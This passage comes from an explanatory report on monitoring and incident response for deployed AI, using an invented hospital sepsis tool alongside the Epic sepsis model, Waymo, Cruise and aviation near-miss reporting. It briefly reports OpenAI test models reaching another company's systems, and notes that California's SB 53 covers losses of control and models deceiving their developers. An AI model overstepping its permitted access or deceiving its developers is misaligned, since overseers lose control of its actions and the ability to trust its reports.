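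A breach shows that a claim is false, but a claim can also be false without one. For example, if the phone records an arrival when the nurse taps a button, a busy nurse can tap it while still in the corridor. Ratiu and colleagues therefore propose indicators that check the other indicators. One counts how often a system caused a loss when none of the lower-level measurements had crossed its limit. If a patient on the ward dies after late treatment in a month when all three figures were within their limits, the hospital is failing to measure something, perhaps how long doctors take to prescribe.

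Another problem is that a small ward has too few cases for one month's result to be reliable. The cancer ward has about ten cases of sepsis a month. Even if the tool's true detection rate is 83 per cent, it will catch fewer than 80 per cent of cases by chance in nearly one month out of four. If its true rate drops to 60 per cent, it will still reach 80 per cent in about one month out of six. Counting six months of cases together would almost certainly reveal the drop, but staff would have to wait six months for the result. On the general wards, which have more than 160 cases a month, they could detect it much sooner. On a small ward, staff have to rely mainly on the leading indicators, because these track things nurses do every day, such as answering warnings and carrying out checks.

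### Drift

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, setting or behaviour that makes earlier test results unreliable. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) write that every prediction model has an expiry date, usually unstated, because patients, treatments and ways of measuring change.

A model's inputs can change while patients' illnesses stay the same. If the hospital buys ear thermometers that read slightly low, the model receives a slightly low temperature for every patient. Engineers call this data drift or covariate drift. In concept drift, the same readings come to mean something different. A temperature of 37 degrees is reassuring in most patients, but much less so once half the ward takes a new drug that suppresses fever. The setting can also change while the model stays the same. If the hospital moves its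 laboratory across town and blood results take four hours instead of two, the model will score patients using older blood samples. Nurses also change how they respond to the model's warnings as they learn to trust or ignore them.

A model's performance can decline while the usual technical measurements, such as memory use, stay normal, as Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) point out in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, a review of 44 studies. An IT department that watches only those measurements would report that the sepsis tool was running normally even if its performance had declined.

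Drift can be slow or sudden. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* tracked an algorithm that the US Veterans Health Administration uses nationwide, and found relatively minor drift between 2016 and 2019. It treats the pandemic years that followed as a separate period of sudden drift. It also warns that gradual drift may be greater at hospitals with more varied patients or faster-changing care. An annual review might be enough for slow drift, but it would be of little help with sudden drift, such as at the start of a pandemic.

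The quickest checks use data the hospital already has. It can compare this week's temperatures, and the share of patients with no recent blood result, with figures from a year ago. It can also track warnings per hundred patients. These checks take little work, but the results are hard to interpret. If warnings double, an input may have gone wrong or influenza may have reached the wards. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that indirect monitoring can also miss drift that matters to patients. Measuring outcomes directly avoids this weakness, but only if the hospital knows which patients actually had sepsis.

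### The warning changes the outcome

Doctors can often confirm sepsis only after the event, so the most important indicator, the detection rate, always describes the past. It also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. The definitions yielded 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases. A hospital that switches definitions halfway through the year will see its detection rate shift even if nothing has changed on the wards.

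A larger difficulty is that a useful warning can prevent the event it predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors see the prediction, give fluids and a steroid, and the blood pressure never falls. In the records this looks like a false alarm, so the model appears less accurate because its warning worked.

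The effect on the hospital's indicator could be large. Suppose 100 patients are heading for sepsis and the tool warns of 80 of them, exactly the required share. Early antibiotics stop the illness in 30 of the 80 before it damages any organ, so these patients never meet the definition of sepsis. The records then show 70 cases, 50 of them with a warning. The detection rate appears to be 71 per cent, which breaches the requirement only because the warnings led to successful treatment. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) reports a simulation in which a model's warnings raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, and the model appeared to detect about 40 per cent less than it really did.

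Acting on a model's predictions can also make the model look more accurate than it is. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that predicts who would survive on a machine that does the work of the lungs. If doctors withhold the machine from patients with a predicted survival below 10 per cent, those patients die, and the prediction looks correct. Retraining the model on these deaths makes it predict even lower survival for similar patients. Sepsis models can have a milder form of this problem. A common definition of sepsis counts a patient as having a suspected infection only if somebody has ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a warning that prompts staff to order both helps the patient meet the definition.

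There are ways around this problem, but none is easy. A hospital could withhold the warnings for a few randomly chosen patients and track their outcomes, but Ansari and colleagues note the ethical objection to doing this once staff rely on a tool. They propose using other data to estimate how often treatment prevents the outcome, then adding the prevented cases back in. This recovered the true figures in their simulations. But the method depends on the assumption that treated and untreated patients do not differ in any unrecorded way, which the hospital cannot test. It also handles only one prediction per patient, whereas the sepsis tool makes one every fifteen minutes.

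The hospital can learn more from patients who received no warning, because no warning can have altered their treatment. Only 1 in 80 of them has sepsis, so reading their notes at random would waste much of a doctor's time. The hospital would do better to review everyone who died or went to intensive care without a warning. This will find the most harmful misses, including any sepsis that was never diagnosed, but it will not produce a detection rate.

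### What a clean record proves

Even if none of the tool's n warnings has led to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be above zero, because the hospital may have been lucky. If each warning causes serious harm with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n warnings without serious harm is (1 − p)ⁿ.

To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5 per cent:

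(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So n × p is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

If n warnings cause no harm, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of harm is below 3/n. After 300 warnings without harm, it can rule out a rate above 1 in 100. It needs 30,000 to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, which takes three years and nine months at 8,000 warnings a year. A single harm raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the hospital would then need about 47,000 warnings in total, which takes almost six years.

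The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. If the supplier retrains the model every six months, the hospital never gets beyond 4,000 warnings on one version. The calculation further assumes that harms are independent, although one bad setting can injure several patients in a weekend, and that somebody notices each harm. If staff fail to connect a patient's kidney damage with an unnecessary antibiotic, the harm will be missing from the record. Twenty hospitals could pool their records and reach 30,000 warnings in about ten weeks, but they would learn little about a hazard that comes from one hospital's staffing.

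The best-known use of this calculation is *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation. American roads had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. Three divided by that rate is 275 million miles, so driverless cars would have to cover that distance without a single death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not settle the question before the cars went on sale. Much of the evidence therefore has to be gathered while the cars are in use and the public is already exposed to the risk.

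### Looking for one conversation in ten thousand

A company that runs a chatbot has plenty of data, but nobody can read all of it. Suppose that 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, for example because the chatbot encourages someone to stop taking their medicine. The company builds a detector that catches 90 per cent of harmful conversations and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of harmless ones. In a million conversations:

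| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag, the company needs about 840 hours of work to find 90 harmful conversations. Most flags are wrong because harmful conversations are rare, not because the detector is bad. The sepsis tool has a much higher false alarm rate, wrongly flagging 17 per cent of patients without sepsis, yet one in five of its warnings is correct because sepsis on the wards is 500 times as common as a harmful conversation.

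Reducing false alarms therefore helps the company more than catching a few extra cases. If the detector caught 99 per cent of harmful conversations instead of 90, reviewers would see nine more of them. If it wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of harmless conversations instead of 1, reviewers would have about 9,000 fewer to read. The company could also run a second detector on everything the first has flagged. If the second performed as well as the first, it would leave 81 harmful conversations and about 100 harmless ones, which a small team could read in two days. That assumes the two detectors make different mistakes, because if both wrongly flag crime novels, for example, the second will remove very little.

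The ten missed conversations are harder to deal with because they are among almost 990,000 others. Reading a thousand unflagged conversations at random would give about a 1 per cent chance of finding one, so the company can't easily check in live use that its detector catches 90 per cent. It can add invented harmful conversations to the live traffic and count how many the detector flags, but this only tests for harms the company has already imagined. Complaints from users can help it find others.

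### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells patient-record software to more than half of American hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every fifteen minutes, as the invented tool does, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) checked the model against the records of 27,697 patients over 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019.

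The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 50 per cent. Epic had reported an AUC of 76 to 83 per cent, but the Michigan team found 63 per cent. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67 per cent), even though it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all hospitalised patients. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly, the group such a tool is meant to help.

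Most of the gap came from how Epic defined success. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model could therefore score well by detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis, the same hazard as in the Dutch tool's data. The Michigan team excluded scores made after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients.

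The study describes a model that Epic has since replaced. The second version, released in 2022, uses a different kind of model and lets each hospital tune it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits. It beat the first version at all four of the health systems they studied, but its results varied a good deal between them:

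| Health system | AUC | Score at which it catches 60 per cent of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 82 per cent | 14 | 13 per cent |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 85 per cent | 29 | 26 per cent |
| Emory Healthcare | 90 per cent | 37 | 25 per cent |
| MetroHealth | 92 per cent | 35 | 20 per cent |

A hospital that copied its threshold from a neighbour could set it badly wrong, since Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch the same share of cases that Emory caught at 37. The model did worst at the two hospital systems made up only of specialist referral centres, which had more sepsis and longer stays. An earlier study of the model's first version found something similar. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that this version performed worse in hospitals with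 more cancer patients, which is another reason for the invented hospital to have tested its tool separately on the cancer ward.

These improved figures still leave some patients out. The second version gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis before it could give one. These patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower a detection rate of 60 per cent to about 42 per cent. Many were probably so ill on arrival that doctors needed no warning, but a ward manager who saw only the 60 per cent figure would not know they had been excluded.

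The alert burden also remains. Staff would have had to assess 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis occurring within twelve hours of a high score. In their silent test, Dutta and colleagues found that the second version performed better in emergency departments, with an AUC of 90 per cent, than on ordinary wards (82 per cent) or in intensive care (76 per cent). They also checked its performance weekly for five and a half months and found no drift.

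Neither study was designed to measure whether the new version saves lives. More than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study found that it performed badly.

### Waymo's record and the closed lanes

Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has some of the best evidence from use of any AI system. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as *Fortune* reported that November in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*

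On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. The cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and a widely shared video showed one trying to pass a line of police cars holding back traffic. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department called this "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city where it offered them. Safety problems had already halted its freeway rides in California once that year.

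Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes, so these events do not appear in its injury figures. Even if they had caused injuries, the average might hardly have moved. If 1 mile in 10,000 ran through a closed lane, and the cars were 100 times as dangerous there as elsewhere, their overall injury rate would rise by about 1 per cent. The people who bear that risk are mostly road workers on foot, and a drop in crashes between cars in the city centre does not protect them. To show that this particular hazard is under control, Waymo needs a separate claim that its cars stay out of closed lanes, with an indicator of how many closures they meet and how many they enter.

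On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls with the federal road safety regulator. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy when it announced the recall. The other concerns junctions where police direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) says it followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signal and then had its view of the officer briefly blocked. Waymo had finished installing the update for this second recall by 6 November.

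Installing an update does not show that it works, so operators need a separate indicator of whether it fixed the problem. The regulator is also investigating Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses while the buses' red lights were flashing. Waymo sent out a software update for this problem late in 2025, but according to Claims Journal, most of the violations happened after that.

The 82 per cent figure also depends on which human drivers are in the comparison. The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting, and many of them drive old cars in bad weather. Someone choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver in a new car would want a different figure. The two groups also need to have driven on similar roads at similar times, since city streets and freeways produce different crashes. People often don't report minor bumps, which makes human drivers look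 safer than they are. An analyst can adjust for most of this, but the result will vary with the adjustments, and here the analyst is Waymo itself. Because the gap is as wide as 82 per cent, some of it would probably remain even after large corrections.

It also concerns injuries. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same 270 million miles. That is so few that even a record without any deaths would only just begin to show that the cars are no deadlier, and the distance is slightly short of what they calculated would be needed to show it.

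In hospitals, the human baseline tends to disappear. At the invented hospital, staff treated 1,400 of 2,000 patients in time during the year before the tool arrived. Three years later, some of those nurses have left and the others have had less practice at spotting sepsis unaided. Wong and colleagues ran into this problem. They wanted to test both versions of the Epic model silently, but the hospitals already depended on the warnings for patient care.

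### What operators do, and what they cannot see

It is hard to say how many organisations monitor their systems in this way. Nirujan and colleagues found many tools for doing so, including drift detectors, audit logs and automatic rules that block an update if it fails a test or if nobody can show where it came from. But many of the 44 studies they reviewed only proposed a design or built a prototype, and fewer tested one in realistic use or over a long period. The tools also rarely connected with one another. A drift detector might raise an alarm that isn't linked to the model version, the person responsible or the evidence an auditor would ask for. The review covers published research, so it may miss good work inside companies, and its two screeners often disagreed at first about which studies to include.

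Hospitals seem to lag behind the research. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients, and *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models* adds that many lack the equipment and expertise for routine monitoring. It also notes that American and European regulators encourage monitoring without specifying how to detect a decline in performance.

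A hospital that rents its model from a supplier can see the patient's record, the score, the nurse's response and, eventually, what happened to the patient. It usually can't see which records the supplier trained the model on, or whether another hospital has recently reported faulty scores. Suppliers differ in how much they disclose. According to Dutta and colleagues, Epic makes available to customers full details of how it developed the second version of its model. A language model accessed over the internet is usually harder to inspect, because the model, its hidden instructions and the filter that screens its answers can all change.

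The nightly test on 200 stored records will reveal a change in the model but not in the patients, because the stored records stay the same. The hospital needs to check its current patients' data too. It also needs to record the model version with every measurement, in line with UL 4600, or it could spend months averaging the results of two models. It could also ask for regular figures from the supplier's other customers and for prompt notice of any serious problem elsewhere, even if the law doesn't require the supplier to report it.

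The supplier, by contrast, can compare scores from hundreds of hospitals, but it does not know that the nurses on one ward have started leaving their phones in a drawer.

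## What happens when something goes wrong?

Monitoring will not catch every problem before it hurts someone, so an organisation also needs a plan for incidents. An incident is an event that caused harm while a system was in use, and a near miss is one that could have caused harm but did not. Staff have to detect an incident, contain it, notify the people who need to know, investigate, correct the causes and share what they have learned, and any of these steps can fail.

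### One weekend at the hospital

On a Thursday in March, the invented hospital's laboratory replaces the machine that counts white blood cells. A high count is often a sign of infection. The new machine files its results under a new code. Doctors can still read the results in the record as before, but the sepsis software accepts only the old code. It treats the missing count as normal, so some patients' scores are now too low.

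On Friday, a nurse sees a patient who is shivering and confused but has a score of only 38. She calls a doctor, and the patient gets antibiotics in time. Nobody files a report because the patient wasn't harmed. On Sunday night, a 58-year-old man on another ward develops sepsis. At midnight the software gives him a score of 52 and sends no warning. With the correct blood count, he would have scored 71. His nurse is due to check on him at two, but she is answering warnings at two other beds and reaches him at half past five. He survives with permanent kidney damage.

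An intensive care doctor detects the problem on Monday morning, when she asks why the man's nurse never got a warning. She could easily have dismissed it as a routine miss, since everyone knows the tool misses one case in five. Kroll and colleagues describe how operators and regulators discounted early incidents with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed and injured hospital patients in the 1980s, because they were so confident in its design. The nightly test doesn't catch the fault, because its stored records still use the old code. The weekly count of patients with no recent blood result would reveal it, but that count is not due until Wednesday.

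The medical director contains the problem by switching the tool off on every ward, and the nurses go back to paper checklists. A rollback would not help, because the sepsis software has not changed. The IT staff copy the logs before anyone restarts the system and overwrites them. They then recalculate the scores of all 550 patients on the wards. Eleven patients should have had a warning, and two of them turn out to have sepsis. Staff hurrying to repair a fault often forget to look for people it has already affected.

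By lunchtime the hospital has told the man and his family, the supplier, and the medical device regulator. The usual mistake is to wait until the cause is certain, but a first notice can state what the hospital knows, what it does not know yet, and when it will write again. The supplier needs to hear quickly because other hospitals may be installing the same laboratory machine.

### Stopping at the nurse

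Investigators working quickly would find that the nurse was three and a half hours late, record "human error" as the cause, and recommend a reminder to all staff. Their facts would be correct, but they would have recorded only one cause. Dobbe calls the pull towards a single explanation "root cause seduction". He also warns of hindsight bias, which leads investigators to look for what an operator did wrong instead of what made sense to the operator at the time.

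A better investigation would ask why the delay made sense. It would find several causes:

- Design: the software treated a missing result as a normal one, and nothing on the phone showed that the count was missing.
- Management of changes: the laboratory told the doctors about its new machine but had no list of the software that used its results.
- Staffing: the ward had two vacant posts, so the nurse had twelve patients that night.
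- Incentives: managers raise late responses to warnings at a nurse's annual review, but never late bedside checks.

With two warnings to answer and a check due, the nurse did what the hospital rewards.

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian crossing the road in Tempe, Arizona, while the test driver was looking at her phone. Most press coverage focused on the driver. As Dobbe recounts, federal investigators named her conduct as the probable cause, but they also found that Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its drivers poorly, and done too little about the complacency that sets in when people monitor automation.

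A broad investigation can also fail by spreading blame so widely that nobody has to change anything. To prevent this, the hospital gives each correction an owner and a date. The supplier will add the new code and make the phone display "blood count missing". The head of the laboratory will announce changes two weeks ahead. The medical director will fill the vacant nursing posts and stop managers from using response times in annual reviews. Organisations tend to make the cheap corrections and postpone the expensive ones, which in this case means filling the nursing posts.

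Before turning the tool back on, the team runs test records from the new machine through it. The team also reopens the safety case, which assumed that blood results would arrive within two hours but did not address whether the software could read them.

Finally, the supplier writes to its other customers, and two of them find the same fault. This step is easy to skip because a supplier may see the incident as one customer's mistake, and some contracts forbid customers to discuss a product's faults.

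### The report that nobody filed

If the nurse who saw the low score on Friday had reported it, the IT staff could have found the fault two days before it injured anyone. Dobbe lists common reasons people do not report: the form is confusing, nothing happens afterwards, or they fear someone will use the information against them or a colleague. The hospital can deal with the first two by shortening the form and answering every report.

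Just culture is meant to deal with the fear by letting staff report honest mistakes without punishment, while still punishing reckless acts. It would protect the nurse who was late on Sunday, but not a nurse who recorded checks he had never made. A common test for cases in between is whether another nurse with the same training, on the same shift, would probably have done the same.

Staff will trust the rule only if they trust the person who applies the test. Dobbe draws on Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot, who recommends separating the process from performance reviews, involving people who know the work, and allowing appeals. Dekker also wants staff to have a say in who makes the judgements. A hospital that leaves every judgement to its personnel department will probably receive few reports.

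Near-miss reports are valuable because a hospital can learn from them without anyone being injured, and because witnesses have less to hide. But many of the reports contain nothing new, and somebody has to read them all to find the few that matter.

### How American aviation collects near misses

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its way into Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

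The Aviation Safety Reporting System started in April 1976 to fill this gap. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can confidentially report anything unsafe to it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for the system but asked NASA to run it. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the aircraft owners' and pilots' association AOPA, the FAA recognised that people would be reluctant to trust a programme run by the body that enforces the rules.

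According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days, and one may telephone the reporter with questions. NASA then removes everything that could identify the reporter, returns the part of the form with the name on it, and destroys the original. If the report describes a danger that an organisation could fix, NASA sends it an alert but can't order it to act. In 2023, after one such alert, Los Angeles airport decided to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather.

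In return, reporters get limited protection. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the time when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

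Pilots have a good reason to report an honest mistake within days, because reporting it gives them protection, although this does not apply if they crashed.

NASA now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month, and has received over 2.3 million since 1976. In February 2026, a quieter month, it received 8,846 and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 250 reports. A system this large needs many expert readers. Its benefits are hard to measure because, as NASA acknowledges, nobody can count the accidents it prevented. Better evidence comes from specific changes that the reports contributed to, such as the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation during critical parts of a flight.

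### Does AI have anything similar?

Anyone can voluntarily report a case involving AI to a public database, but AI mostly lacks the other conditions. No neutral body with a large expert staff receives confidential reports from the people who build and use AI systems, and no regulator offers those people general protection in return for reporting.

Aviation's protection for people who report incidents would be the hardest part of its system to copy for AI. Pilots fear losing their licence, and the FAA can promise not to suspend it. An engineer at an AI company usually has no licence and is more likely to fear dismissal or a lawsuit over a confidentiality agreement, neither of which a regulator can simply waive. An AI version would need a law that protects people who report from their employers and limits how courts may use the reports. Other industries have adapted the aviation model, with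 NASA running a similar system for railway workers and American health care and firefighting building their own.

Such a system would be unusually useful for AI because thousands of organisations rent the same few models. A fault that one hospital notices in its notes assistant may be present in all the others.

### Why the databases cannot give a rate

The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, is the best-known public collection. Anyone can submit a case, usually with a link to a news story. Editors check that an AI system was involved in actual or near harm, then open a new entry or add the story to an existing one. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 new incidents in the database for 2024, 56 per cent more than the year before.

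The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched its own monitor in 2023. Its software scans news from around the world, picks out stories about harm from AI, and groups those about the same event. The OECD calls events that caused harm "incidents" and those that could plausibly have led to harm "hazards", though safety engineers use "hazard" differently. The monthly counts rose steeply after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. AI use and newspapers' interest in AI both grew at that time, so it is unclear from the counts how much each contributed to the rise.

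Neither collection can be used to calculate a rate, because neither has a denominator, such as the number of patients a tool has scored. Suppose one sepsis tool has 12 entries and is used in 600 hospitals, while a rival has 3 entries and is used in 20. The first has one entry for every 50 hospitals, and the rival has one for about every 7. The entries also range in scale from a single faked photograph to an algorithm that affected thousands of families. The man with kidney damage would appear in neither collection unless a journalist heard about him.

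Aviation's figures have the same limitation. NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a fall of 39 per cent, most likely because the pandemic grounded much of the fleet. NASA also does not verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*. Collections of incident reports can help a hospital find hazards, but they cannot show whether AI is becoming safer.

### Three duties to report

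Voluntary reports leave out whatever people prefer to keep quiet, so some governments require reports of serious cases. This is how three such duties stand in December 2026:

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California's SB 53 | US standing order on automated vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of "high-risk" AI systems | Developers of the most powerful models | Carmakers and operators named in the order |
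| What | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | Catastrophic harm; stolen model weights or loss of control that leads to death or injury; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Crashes in which the automated system was on within the previous 30 seconds |
| To whom | National market surveillance authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services | The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) |
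| How fast | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most widespread harms | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 5 days for serious crashes; monthly for lesser ones |
| In force | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Since January 2026 | Since 2021; current version since June 2025 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, postponed the main rules on high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The omnibus does not list Article 73, which contains the reporting duty, among the postponed provisions. But it does postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and without them the duty has little to apply to. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, takes this view in its *Draft guidelines for public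 consultation on artificial intelligence*, which gives the same two dates for the reporting duty.

Many older systems may never be covered. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a company that sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling it without new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

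Under the Commission's draft guidance, an indirect link between an AI system and the harm is enough to trigger the duty to report, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. For example, a provider would have to report if its system misread a scan and the doctor then chose the wrong treatment. The European Commission's *Article 73* limits this duty for providers of medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights, such as unlawful discrimination, because separate rules on devices already cover injuries. If the invented hospital were in the EU, the supplier would report the man's kidney damage under those rules and not under the AI Act.

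Under a separate part of the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal test reached another company's systems. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of this about a week afterwards and later acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. OpenAI informed both the AI Office and the public. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the law covered this incident but may not cover future ones. By late November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

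All three duties in the table cover near misses poorly. The American order covers only crashes, so Waymo would not have had to report a car that entered a closed freeway lane and hit nothing. Under SB 53, a loss of control that injures nobody does not have to be reported unless it meets one of the other definitions. A narrow duty keeps regulators from being overwhelmed by reports, but they will usually hear about a hazard only after it has hurt someone.

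### What Cruise left out

How well a duty to report works also depends on what the company puts in the report. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then pulled towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries. Engineers hired to examine the crash found that the software had mistaken it for a side impact, and the car was designed to move out of traffic after a side impact.

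Cruise also hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to review how it had dealt with the authorities. The firm reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before Cruise met regulators and city officials on 3 October. At those meetings, Cruise's staff planned to play the video rather than describe what it showed. Connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing all of it clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The company also left it out of its statements to the press and its first written reports to NHTSA, which at that time required a report within one day and an update after ten.

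Quinn Emanuel's explanation was that Cruise's leaders were focused on correcting news stories that blamed their car for a collision a human driver had started. The law firm criticised poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not conclude that employees had set out to deceive regulators. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. The review was severe for one that the company had paid for, but it found less serious wrongdoing than Cruise later admitted, which is a good reason not to rely on a company's own inquiry alone.

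The fines were small for a company of this size: $1.5 million to NHTSA, $500,000 in the criminal case and $112,500 to California's utilities regulator. Losing its permits hurt Cruise more. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended them on 24 October 2023, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. The department said it had at first seen the video only up to the car's initial stop, and had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video.

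In the three weeks between the crash and the suspension, Cruise's other cars kept driving in San Francisco with the same software. The company recalled all 950 of its cars in November to change how they respond after a collision.

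## Who is responsible, and who can stop a system?

Cruise's cars kept running until a regulator stopped them. The invented hospital switched off its sepsis tool on the morning it found the fault, because the medical director had the authority and was at work. On a Sunday night it might have taken longer. A nurse in charge who suspects the scores are wrong may not know whether she can turn the tool off, who to call, or who would take the blame if a patient then developed sepsis without a warning.

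### Four components from aviation

Airlines settle such questions in advance through a safety management system, which is an organisation's standing policies, roles and procedures for managing safety. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body for air transport, divides the system into four components:

| Component | In an airline | For the sepsis tool |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Managers set safety aims and name the people who answer for them | A short document names who accepts risks and who may switch the tool off |
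| Risk management | Staff look for hazards before a change, such as a new route, and choose controls | A team analyses the cancer ward before the tool goes live there |
| Assurance | The airline uses flight data, audits and reports to check that the controls work | The hospital measures detection, response times and bedside checks every month |
| Promotion | Staff get training and hear about safety problems | Nurses learn that the tool is weak on patients without a fever, and hear what came of their reports |

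American rules also require an airline to name an accountable executive, who has final authority over its operations and controls their funding and staffing. The executive needs that control because many safety problems are expensive to fix. After the March incident, the hospital's medical director was supposed to fill two nursing posts, but can't do that if the finance director has frozen hiring. The hospital's accountable executive should therefore be its chief executive, even if the medical director makes the everyday decisions about the tool.

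### Supplier, hospital and nurse

The supplier knows how it trained the model and can change the software. The hospital chooses the wards, the threshold and the number of nurses, and the nurse sees the patient. It is fair to start by holding each responsible for what they can know and change. In the March incident, the supplier would be responsible for software that treated a missing blood count as normal, and the hospital for replacing a laboratory machine without checking which software used its results. The nurse would be responsible for very little, because nothing on her phone showed that a count was missing.

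Contracts can move responsibility away from whoever could have prevented the harm. For example, the supplier's manual might require clinicians to verify every score. The supplier could cite that requirement after any accident, although no ward has enough staff to recheck every patient every fifteen minutes. Responsibility can also be unclear for settings that both sides can change. If the supplier had offered the twelve-hour block on repeat warnings as a default and the hospital had accepted it, each could have assumed that the other had checked it. The hospital and the supplier need a list of such settings that names one person responsible for each.

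It should be easier to stop the tool than to start it again:

| Who | What they can stop | What has to happen before a restart |
|---|---|---|
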